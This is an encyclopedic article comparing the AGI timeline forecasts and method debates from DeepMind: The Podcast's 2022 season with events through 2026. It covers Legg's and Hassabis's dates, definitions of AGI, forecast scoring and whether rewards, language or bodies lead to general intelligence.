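# DeepMind: The Podcast, season 2 (2022): its predictions about AGI compared with what followed

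## The 2022 podcast season and how its predictions can be scored

In *DeepMind: The Podcast*, a series about artificial intelligence (AI), the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry interviews researchers at DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 and renamed Google DeepMind in 2023. The first season came out in 2019, and DeepMind released the nine episodes of the second between 25 January and 15 March 2022. Several guests in the second season talked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the broad range of cognitive abilities that people have. Two of them, DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, said when they expected it to arrive. Their predictions can be compared with almost five years of events, up to December 2026.

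### The episodes and their written record

Most of the season was not about AGI. DeepMind's published episode list ranges from protein folding and nuclear fusion to weather forecasts and football tactics. Five episodes bear on how general AI might come about or what people should do about it.

| Episode | Released in 2022 | Guests | Openly available text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, "Speaking of intelligence" | 25 January | Geoffrey Irving, Chris Dyer, Angeliki Lazaridou, Lisa Anne Hendricks, Laura Weidinger | Description and guest list |
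| 4, "Let's get physical" | 8 February | Raia Hadsell, Viorica Patraucean, Jan Humplik, Akhil Raju, Doina Precup | Description and guest list |
| 5, "The road to AGI" | 15 February | Shane Legg, David Silver, Doina Precup, Jackson Broshear, Raia Hadsell | Timestamped excerpts, description and guest list |
| 8, "Fair for all" | 1 March | Sasha Brown, William Isaac, Shakir Mohamed, Kevin McKee, Obum Ekeke | Description and guest list |
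| 9, "The promise of AI" | 15 March | Demis Hassabis | Timestamped excerpts, description and guest list |

The main written source for episodes 5 and 9 is William Kiely's *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022), a post on the internet forum LessWrong. Kiely transcribed the passages on AGI that he found noteworthy and timestamped each one. The other three episodes have only a one-paragraph description each. Episode 2, *Speaking of intelligence* (2022), was about whether teaching language to a computer is enough to create AGI. Episode 4, *Let's get physical* (2022), was about whether intelligence needs a body, and episode 8, *Fair for all* (2022), was about bias and misuse. The descriptions show which questions the episodes raised, but not how any guest answered them.

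Kiely's excerpts also have gaps, including an important one where Fry asked Legg what AGI would look like. Kiely noted that Legg answered at length but did not include the answer. In Hassabis's forecast, "AGI" is in square brackets because Kiely supplied the word from context. The official guest lists are also incomplete. Hadsell, DeepMind's director of robotics, speaks in episode 5 at 21:44 but is missing from the list of interviewees in DeepMind's *The road to AGI* (2022).

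The release dates are also later than the interviews. In the trailer of 10 January, DeepMind (2022) described the season as "recorded over six months", so many of the conversations probably took place in the second half of 2021. A guest who spoke of AGI "in a decade" may have been counting from 2021, so the decade would end in 2031. Fry seems to have written some of her narration after the interviews, since in episode 5 she says a 2021 paper came out "last year".

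DeepMind commissioned the series and had reasons both to excite listeners and to reassure them. Excitement helps with recruitment and with the parent company, and a reassured public is less likely to call for restrictions. In its press release, DeepMind called the podcast "chart-topping" and promised "exclusive access". The launch post, *DeepMind: The Podcast returns for Season 2* (Fildes, Yousif and colleagues, 2022), gave a more sober aim, which was to help people understand AI's potential and how researchers create it. Hassabis told Fry much the same in episode 9, and added that he did not think society was ready for AGI. Such a warning is unusual in an advertisement, but warning about a technology's power can also promote the firm that builds it.

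DeepMind's publicity motive is a reason to check the podcast's claims against outside evidence and to remember that the company chose which parts of the recordings to release, but it is a poor guide to whether the claims were true. Legg, for instance, traces his forecast to a 2009 blog post, written the year before he co-founded DeepMind, so the forecast cannot have come from the company's need for publicity.

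### AI in early 2022

Two kinds of system dominated discussion of AGI at the time, and they learn in quite different ways. A large language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and training adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

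P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model writes by picking a probable next token, adding it to the text and repeating. This method can be applied to many tasks, such as translation, exam questions and computer code, because they can be presented as text to continue.

In 2020 the American company OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020). The model had 175 billion parameters and could take on a new task after seeing a few examples in its input. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and mostly lacked that ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). In December 2021, weeks before the season began, DeepMind followed with Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) compared Gopher with earlier language models on 124 tasks,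 and it did better on 100 of them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0%, against 43.9% for GPT-3, an estimated 89.8% for human experts and 25% for guessing. The gains were large in general knowledge and reading, and small in mathematics and logic. Rae and colleagues thought it unlikely that greater size alone would bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Hassabis and all five guests of episode 2 were co-authors of the Gopher paper. ChatGPT, which brought such models to the general public, was released ten months after the season began.

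Reinforcement learning, the method that had made DeepMind famous, works by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that lead to higher reward more likely. In the board game Go, the reward can be as simple as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After enough games, the system favours moves that tended to end in wins, including some that no human player had thought of, without anyone having to show it a good move. Episode 5 discussed at length DeepMind's MuZero, which learned Go, chess and a set of video games this way without being given the rules. Unlike a language model, a reinforcement learner can do without an enormous stock of human writing, but somebody has to choose the reward, which is often hard outside games.

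### What counts as AGI

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on military technology. Legg, who did not know of that paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, as the name of a field of study. But people soon began to ask when AGI would arrive, and Legg told Fry in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) that the word then needed a definition he had not supplied.

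*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine definitions of AGI. Legg's is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, which Morris and colleagues wrote left open "what tasks?" and "which people?". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues proposed several levels instead of a single threshold. An AI is a "Competent AGI" if it performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert AGI" at the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional AGI" at the 99th. They placed Legg's definition at the competent level and OpenAI's at the exceptional level. Two people could therefore agree about every future event and still give dates for "AGI" many years apart. Legg told Fry that he often finds this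 when he talks to people whose timelines differ from his.

By 2025 Legg had divided AGI into minimal and full AGI. In the Google DeepMind interview, he defined minimal AGI as an AI that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything human cognition can achieve, including what exceptional people do, such as inventing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. He expected full AGI to follow minimal AGI by about three to six years.

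Whether a dated prediction comes true can depend on whether the speaker meant minimal or full AGI. Suppose that in 2029 an AI can do any mental task one would expect of an ordinary person, but nothing like the work of Einstein. A prediction of "AGI by 2030" has then come true for minimal AGI but is likely to fail for full AGI. Legg now ties his old forecast to minimal AGI. There is little reason to suspect that he chose an easier definition after making the forecast, because Morris and colleagues credited him with nearly the same wording in 2023 and cited his 2008 work for it. It is less clear which kind Hassabis meant. The excerpts from episode 9 contain no definition, but he expected AI to produce new scientific theories on the way to AGI, which minimal AGI does not require.

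Even minimal AGI is not precisely defined. Legg proposed a two-stage test to Fry. An AI would first face perhaps thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure would rule it out. If it passed, a team of people would get a month or two, with full access to its workings, to find any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI cannot. This test is far stricter than the standard in two papers Legg co-authored, "Levels of AGI" and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which is median performance on *most* tasks. An AI with one persistent weakness, such as miscounting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram, could be AGI by the papers' standard and still fail the test Legg proposed in the interview.

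AI abilities don't arrive in the order that the terms "minimal AGI" and "full AGI" suggest. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" for AGI. They list among AI's achievements a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, which is work for exceptional mathematicians. AI can evidently do some of what full AGI requires while still failing at things that minimal AGI includes. So neither a brilliant result nor a silly mistake is enough to show whether AGI has arrived or is far off.

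### How to score a prediction

A prediction can be scored if it states what will happen, by when, and how likely the speaker thinks it is. The Gopher paper includes forecasts that come close to this standard. In September 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best accuracy that any AI system would reach on the MMLU exam by given dates. Their average was 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023. It is clear what these numbers refer to, and although the averages carry no probability, they can be scored by how far they were from the actual results.

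Statements made in conversation seldom specify a clear event, a date and a probability. Legg gave even odds of AGI around 2030, but whether AGI has arrived depends on which of the definitions above is used. Hassabis said he "wouldn't be super surprised" by AGI in the next decade or two, which gives a ten-year range but no probability. Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, called his view of the route to AGI a hypothesis and declined to guarantee it. Later events can make it look better or worse, but there is no date by which it can be judged wrong. The guests also gave advice, for example about a pause in development, which can only be compared with what companies and governments later did.

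The usual measure for a claim that has all its parts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
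| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards forecasters for stating what they believe. If the real chance of the event is *q*, a forecast of *p* scores (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) on average, which is lowest when *p* = *q*. Someone who believes the chance is 10% but says 50% to sound bold can expect to score 0.25 instead of 0.09.

Legg's forecast of even odds, in the middle row, scores 0.25 whatever happens, so no single outcome can show it to be right or wrong. If he had made a hundred such forecasts, one could count whether about half came true, but he has only one that matters.

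Legg's forecast is more informative when compared with others made at the time. Against a contemporary who gave AGI by the same date a 10% chance, Legg would score better by 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56 if AGI arrives in time, and worse by 0.24 if it does not. The comparison is fair only if both meant the same thing by AGI, and it cannot be completed until the date has passed.

Until then, the available evidence can only show whether AI has progressed faster or slower than informed people expected when the season was in production. On the MMLU exam, it progressed faster. In September 2021, the forecasters expected a score of 57.1% by June 2022, but Gopher's score of 60.0% was published by December 2021.

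## When AGI would arrive: the dates given by Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis

According to Kiely's excerpts, Legg told Fry early in episode 5 that he had always felt there was "about a 50-50 chance" of AGI "somewhere around 2030-ish", and that this still seemed reasonable. He said that if the next ten years brought progress comparable to the previous ten, there was maybe "some chance" of AGI within a decade. If it took longer, he suggested perhaps "three decades or so".

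The two halves of this answer are hard to reconcile. Anyone who gives even odds by 2030 must give at least even odds by 2031 or 2032, a decade after the interview, but "maybe there's some chance" normally means less than even odds. The fallback of three decades is also strange, because it skips the 2030s and 2040s, when most of the remaining probability would presumably fall. Legg was probably speaking loosely. He has repeated the first half for years, so it is the one worth scoring.

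### Where Legg's date came from

Legg explained the forecast more fully in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He formed his view around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book persuaded him that computing power and the world's data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. Algorithms that could use them would then become very valuable, so people would look for them. Better algorithms would in turn make computers and data more valuable and attract more investment. From these trends, Legg calculated that developers in the 2020s should be able to train models on much more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. He thought big things would start to happen then and eventually lead to AGI.

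The part about data came true, since large language models now train on trillions of tokens. But nobody can work out from the growth of data how many years separate the first such model from AGI, and Legg's argument does little to address that gap. In 2023 he was relying on a judgment about the research itself. He listed what the models lacked, including a memory for specific recent events, factual reliability, an understanding of video and step-by-step reasoning before answering, and saw no "big blockers" among them.

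Patel also read out a blog post from 2011 in which Legg gave his forecast as a log-normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. A log-normal distribution is a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. The mode is the single likeliest date, the mean is the average, and the date of even odds (the median) lies between them. If the waiting time in years has parameters μ and σ, then:

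mode = exp(μ − σ²), median = exp(μ), mean = exp(μ + σ²/2)

Counting from 2011, the mode is 14 years and the mean 17, which makes σ about 0.36 and the median about 16 years. Taken literally, the 2011 forecast gave even odds of AGI by about the start of 2027 and about a one in ten chance that it would come after 2036. Legg puts the even-odds date at 2028, a small difference compared with the width of the curve. By either date, the "2030-ish" he gave Fry was slightly later than his earlier written forecast.

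He has since gone back to 2028. He gave Patel a 50% chance of AGI by that year and joked that somebody would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, so the deadline is presumably the end of 2028. In the Google DeepMind interview of December 2025, he guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, with a range of one to five, and confirmed that his odds for 2028 were still 50-50. He repeated the figure to the *Financial Times* in September 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese-language report *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

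### Hassabis's date moves closer

In episode 9 Hassabis said AGI was coming "relatively soon", broke off to add that he "wouldn't be super surprised", and finished with "in the next decade or two". He may have been predicting AGI within 20 years, or saying only that he wouldn't be astonished if it arrived by then. The second reading is much weaker, since a person might say that about something they thought had a one-in-five chance. Ten minutes later Fry called it "this sort of 20-year prediction", keeping only the far end of his range. In the excerpt, Hassabis answers her next question without correcting her.

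Nearly all of Hassabis's later forecasts put AGI closer. By May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4, he was saying human-level AI could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*). In April 2026, in the interview *Demis Hassabis* on the 20VC podcast, he saw "a very good chance" of AGI within five years. According to 澎湃新闻's Chinese-language article *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he shortened that forecast to three to five years in June and two to three in October. The October figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* profile, in which he said "I'm updating nearer and nearer" (quoted by Kanchwala in *'It's Soon'*).

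| When he said it | What he said | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | "In the next decade or two" | 2032 to 2042 |
| May 2023 | Could be "just a few years" | From about 2026 |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031, give or take one |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

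Hassabis's estimates probably changed less smoothly than the table suggests. Kanchwala notes that other outlets reported longer estimates from him in early 2026, and *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes his long-standing answer as at least five to ten more years.

When the 20VC interviewer asked Hassabis whether AGI was now closer than he had expected, he replied "Not really". He and Legg had estimated in 2010, by extending trends in computing and algorithms, that AGI would take about 20 years, and he said, "I think we're pretty much on track". According to McDowell (2026), he told a Stanford audience in June that the "broad arcs" of the 2010 plan had gone "unbelievably well".

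Twenty years from 2010 is 2030. That agrees well with what Hassabis said in April 2026, but less well with what he told Fry in 2022, because a range of 2032 to 2042 would have put the plan two to twelve years behind schedule. On a generous reading, "in the next decade" covers any date up to 2032, and so includes 2030, but nobody who heard "a decade or two" would have guessed that he meant 2030. Between 2022 and October 2026, the near end of his range moved about four years earlier and the far end about thirteen, so he may be on track now. If AGI does arrive in 2028 or 2029, his 2022 answer will have been too cautious.

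By 2026 Hassabis was also using a demanding definition of AGI. He told 20VC that AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, and he has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI that knows only the science of the early twentieth century has to work out Einstein's theories for itself. This is close to what Legg calls full AGI, which he expects three to six years after minimal AGI, or around 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI comes in 2028. Legg was the more optimistic of the two in 2022, but if both mean what they say, Hassabis now expects AI of this level sooner than Legg does.

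### Whether the passing years count against Legg

Legg has kept the same date while the time left has shrunk, and a simple example shows why that needs a justification. Suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and the total chance is 50% over the eight years from the start of 2022 to the start of 2030. The chance of a year passing without AGI is then 0.5^(1/8), or about 92%, so the yearly chance of arrival is about 8%.

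- Chance of arrival by the end of 2026 (five years): 1 − 0.5^(5/8) ≈ 35%
- If it has not arrived by then, chance over the next three years: 1 − 0.5^(3/8) ≈ 23%

On these assumptions, a forecaster who began at 50% and saw no AGI in five years should have dropped to 23%. In September 2026 Legg still gave a 50% chance of AGI within a little over two years. That requires a yearly chance of about 26%, roughly three times the yearly chance these assumptions imply.

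Assuming the same chance of AGI every year is unfair to Legg, who always thought it likelier to arrive in the late 2020s than in the early 2020s. His 2011 curve accounts for this, but given that AGI had not arrived by September 2026, it puts the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, not 50%. To get back to 50%, he needs evidence that is about two and a half times as likely to appear if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't.

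Legg may well have good reason to keep his date, since a forecast should depend on what happened during the wait as well as on how long the wait has been. In October 2026, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Expert forecasters, AI researchers and the general public had all expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. One of the gaps on Legg's 2023 list had also narrowed by December 2025, when he described models that reason step by step before they answer.

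Other gaps remained. In the same conversation, Legg said that AI was still poor at learning new skills over an extended period, a weakness closely related to the missing memory he had described to Patel. Minimal AGI can arrive only when the slowest ability does, so rapid progress on average is weaker evidence than it looks. It would also be quite a coincidence if the good news had offset the lost time so exactly that 50% by 2028 was the right answer every year. Legg's 50% is best treated as a rounded opinion that has held up well, rather than an estimate precise to the percentage point.

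### What other forecasters expected

In 2022 both men expected AGI much sooner than most of their field did. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 738 machine learning researchers that summer, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2059, almost 30 years after Legg's date. When AI Impacts repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in late 2023, after ChatGPT had come out, the date moved up to 2047.

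Part of the gap comes from definitions. AI Impacts asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Minimal AGI only has to match what people typically do in cognitive tasks, at any price. The researchers' answers were also very sensitive to wording. When asked in 2023 about every *occupation* instead of every task, they gave even odds by 2116, almost 70 years later than for tasks. The two questions sound much the same, so neither median deserves much weight as a date.

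Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, had two questions about when AGI would arrive. The easier one required a single system to pass a conversation test, a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and to learn an old video game. In early 2022, its median forecast was in the early 2040s. The harder question added robotics and a much tougher conversation test, and its median was in the 2050s. Forecasters moved both dates much earlier that spring, after a series of new models came out.

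Hassabis's "decade or two" was therefore close to the optimistic end of informed opinion, and Legg's 2030 was beyond it. The gap between Legg and the others has since narrowed, almost entirely because the researchers and the Metaculus forecasters have moved their dates much closer to his. This suggests that he judged the speed of progress well, though his date could still prove too early.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

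Some people think AGI has already arrived. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, announced the "AGI era". "For me personally, I do think we're there," he said, as quoted in AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips and was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre.

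The best evidence on their side comes from a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-3. An AI is placed in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and has to explore to work out the goal and how to reach it. Using software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. With the organisers' standard software, it scored 62.7%. Legg's definition uses the term "artificial agent", so there is a fair case for counting the supporting software as part of the AI and using the higher figure.

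The consultancy Forrester argued more broadly in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that critics were moving the goalposts by asking for abilities that would amount to superintelligence. Some of the proposed requirements are far beyond most people, and AI has met some of those too. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that in November 2026 AI helped to produce a machine-checked proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis.

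Those who disagree say that success at particular tasks, however hard, does not prove generality. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 said of Astra, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and the computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age that the puzzles measure only one part of intelligence. TechSpot (2026) noted that Astra trailed Anthropic's Claude in some areas. AGI Society added that OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow came from a different, stronger model, so the proof can't count as evidence of Astra's generality.

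Scores from older models are little help here. Fortune (2026) described a test by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that divides intelligence into ten areas. GPT-5 scored 57% on it, but that model came out a year before Astra.

Legg's two-stage test gives a clearer answer than the argument over the word. Astra's published results cover only part of the first stage, the large set of ordinary human tasks, and many of them are for other kinds of task. Its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, is not evidence that it fails this stage, since most people would do far worse. Its 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, is evidence of failure only if an ordinary person could do the tasks it missed. None of the scores shows whether Astra could learn an unfamiliar job over several months, as a new employee does.

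The second stage, the search for failures, would require OpenAI to give outsiders full access to Astra. They could start with the weaknesses Hassabis described in April 2026, when he said that current systems could fail at quite elementary things if someone asked the same question in a slightly different way. He also listed long-term planning and learning after training among the abilities they lacked.

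By December 2026 nobody had shown that any AI could pass even the first stage of Legg's test, so by his standard AGI had not arrived. Legg said in September that it was too early to declare it, and that he didn't think Astra met OpenAI's definition either. He works for a competitor and had a reason to play down OpenAI's success, but he hadn't raised his standard to exclude Astra, since he described essentially the same test to Patel in 2023, three years earlier. The papers he co-authored use a looser standard, typical human performance on *most* cognitive tasks. By that standard, Forrester's "barely competent" AGI is a defensible description of the AI of late 2026.

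## Which methods would lead to AGI: rewards, language or bodies

In episode 5, David Silver suggested that DeepMind might already have a method that would produce AGI. Fry introduced him as believing that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind MuZero, could lead to AGI by itself. Episodes 2 and 4 were about two other candidates, language and the control of a body.

### Silver's case for rewards

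Silver had made his argument in "Reward is Enough", a 2021 paper with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. According to the long extracts in TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021), the argument starts from animals. A squirrel that wants only to avoid hunger has to find nuts, so it needs good senses and control of its limbs. Nuts run out in winter, so it also has to store them, remember where they are and stop other animals from stealing them. Avoiding hunger in a difficult world therefore requires memory and social skill, so the squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for either.

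Silver and his co-authors generalised from this, arguing that a learner which keeps adjusting its behaviour to gain more reward should develop every ability its environment repeatedly requires. The natural world requires many, including perception, planning and dealing with others, so a good enough learner in a world that rich should become generally intelligent, almost regardless of which reward it pursues. If they are right, researchers need one powerful learning algorithm and one rich environment, and don't have to work out how each ability functions and then join the parts together.

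The title covers a weak claim and a strong one. Sutton defended the weak one in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), where he said that reward is enough for the problem, "not for the solution". He added that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". Later events can't refute a claim so close to a definition. The strong claim, which Fry attributed to Silver, is that reinforcement learning alone could get all the way to AGI. In Kiely's excerpts, Silver calls this a hypothesis and says he cannot guarantee that powerful enough algorithms exist, but he thought the possibility of a complete path to AGI was reason enough "to try really really hard".

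### Where the reward comes from

Raia Hadsell, DeepMind's director of robotics, wondered "where do we get that reward from", since rewards are hard to design. She also found it hard to imagine a single reward "so all-consuming that it would drive learning everything else".

When Fry asked Silver about this, he called the question "slightly off the mark". He said that researchers could perhaps use almost any reward, and that if the environment was complex enough, "amazing things will happen". He expected many forms of intelligence, including ones that control satellites, sail boats or win at chess.

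His reply moves the difficulty from the reward to the environment. MuZero became superhuman at chess without learning anything about the world outside the game, because chess doesn't require it. The only environment known to have produced general intelligence is the natural world, where evolution had billions of years of trials, and a kitchen robot can't fail that many times. The paper offered no theoretical guarantee about how much experience a learner would need. The data scientist Herbert Roitblat told TechTalks that trial and error might be enough if time were unlimited, but otherwise resembled monkeys typing at random. He also pointed out that reinforcement learning begins only after somebody has specified the reward and the possible actions, which he considered the real problem of general intelligence.

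Hadsell's doubt about a single reward also has some mathematics behind it. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accepted that one number could drive an agent to acquire knowledge, to imitate and even to develop a language. They objected that it handles conflicting goals badly. Silver and his co-authors had proposed to combine several goals in a weighted sum, but some sensible compromises can never win under any weights. Suppose a kitchen robot can behave in three ways:

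| Behaviour | Cleanliness | Safety | Reward with weight *w* on cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans at any cost | 10 | 0 | 10*w* |
| Does nothing | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − *w*) |
| Cleans carefully | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Whatever *w* is, either the first or the second behaviour earns at least 5, so the robot never learns to clean carefully. A different formula, such as one that counts only the lower of the two scores, would fix this. But the designer has to anticipate the problem and choose that formula, which raises Hadsell's question again.

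The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave a related example in *Reward Is Not Enough*. A designer wants a bird to sing well and so rewards it more the better it sings. The same reward also affects how the bird divides its time between practising and looking for food. The bird therefore gets little reward for practising while it still sings badly, which is when it most needs to practise.

### Whether language is enough

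Episode 2 is about whether language is enough for AGI. People who doubt that it is usually point to grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for. A model trained only on text can learn that "lemon" often appears near "sour" without ever having tasted a lemon.

Without a transcript, the guests' published work is the best guide to their answers. All five had co-written the Gopher paper, which expressed doubts about how much greater size alone could improve a model's mathematics and logic. The paper also described turning Gopher into a conversation partner, either by putting instructions in its input or by training it further on dialogue. DeepMind was therefore experimenting with chatbots almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

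ChatGPT and its successors got further by learning from text than many researchers, including Hassabis, had expected. In August 2024 he returned to the podcast for an episode that Fry titled *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis*. The episode description attributes the phrase "unreasonably effective" to him and lists conceptual understanding and abstraction among the abilities that had emerged unexpectedly. Google was selling its own chatbots by then, so his praise for them is weak evidence. His surprise is stronger evidence, because he had co-written the Gopher paper and knew as well as anyone what such models could do in 2021. It seems that models can learn a good deal about the world from what people have written about it.

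Then, from late 2024, developers brought reinforcement learning back. They now build a "reasoning model", which works through a problem in writing before it answers, in roughly three steps:

1. The model learns to predict an enormous amount of human text. It receives no reward at this stage.
2. People rate its answers, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. ChatGPT's training ended here.
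3. The model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. A correct answer earns a reward, and training makes the kind of working that led to it more likely.

The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* names reinforcement learning as the technology behind these models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually clean test of how much reinforcement learning adds. Its model R1-Zero skipped the second step and went straight from predicting text to checkable problems. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of such reasoning to copy in this phase.

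DeepSeek mainly rewarded correct answers, and useful ways of reasoning appeared because they helped to earn that reward, as Silver would have predicted.

The starting figure of 15.6% counts against him, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen something that the learner already does now and then. A model that solves about one problem in six gets rewards often enough to learn from them. A system that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. This difficulty hardly arises in Go, because one player wins even when both play at random. With language and mathematics, developers got round it by first training on human text, which also gave the models their knowledge of history, law and cookery. Reward then made an already general system much better at reasoning, so it was wrong to conclude from ChatGPT that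 rewards were unimportant. But the strong claim remains unproven, because no one has yet produced a general system from reward alone.

### Silver's return to experience

Silver wants AI to move beyond the mixture. In April 2025 he told Fry, "We want to go beyond what humans know", and said this would need a different type of method. In *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, Kahn (2026) shows how human feedback could hold a program back, using a move that DeepMind's AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it later proved key to the win. If human raters had given the rewards, they might have trained the program not to play it. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predicted that a new generation of AI would become superhuman by learning mostly from its own experience.

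Events since then have supported half of this. Checkable rewards have let AI surpass its human teachers, most clearly in mathematics, where software can check a proof line by line. But AI has done this even when it started from human knowledge. The systems that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and solve other famous problems in 2026 had begun as language models, as had AlphaProof, a mathematics system that Silver worked on at DeepMind.

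Silver is now testing the strong claim directly. He left DeepMind in January 2026 to run a London company, Ineffable Intelligence, which is building what he calls a superlearner. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by his investors Huang and Lin, describes the approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." The system is meant to discover everything, from basic movement to new science, through the consequences of its own actions. The company raised $1.1 billion in April, when it had no product and no revenue, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. By September, four more of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues had joined him, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. The funding and recruits show that investors and former colleagues take the idea seriously, but the company has not yet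 published a result that would support it.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

On its website, DeepMind promised that listeners to episode 4 would find out "if having a body is an important part of intelligence". In the podcast listing, it assumed the answer and promised to explain why physical intelligence is "a necessary part of intelligence". Neither description gives the guests' reasons, so it would be unfair to attribute the claim to any of them.

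Language models are strong evidence that AI doesn't need a body to become intelligent, at least in abstract thought, since they reached research mathematics without ever handling a physical object. They learned about the physical world indirectly, from text written by people with bodies and, for many newer models, from images and video too.

Controlling a body might instead be an ability that an AGI must have, depending on how AGI is defined. Legg's definition covers cognitive tasks, so clumsy hands would not disqualify an AI, though a poor sense of space might.

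In either case, AI has gained physical skills late, and partly through language. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks. That is remarkable for a general-purpose model but still far too unreliable for a real robot near people. Models built for robots do better on narrower work. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, though one failure in 25 is a lot on a production line. The website's description of episode 4 also mentions that some robotics demonstrations are "faking it", a useful warning about any company's demonstrations,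 including DeepMind's.

### Which goals the AI would have

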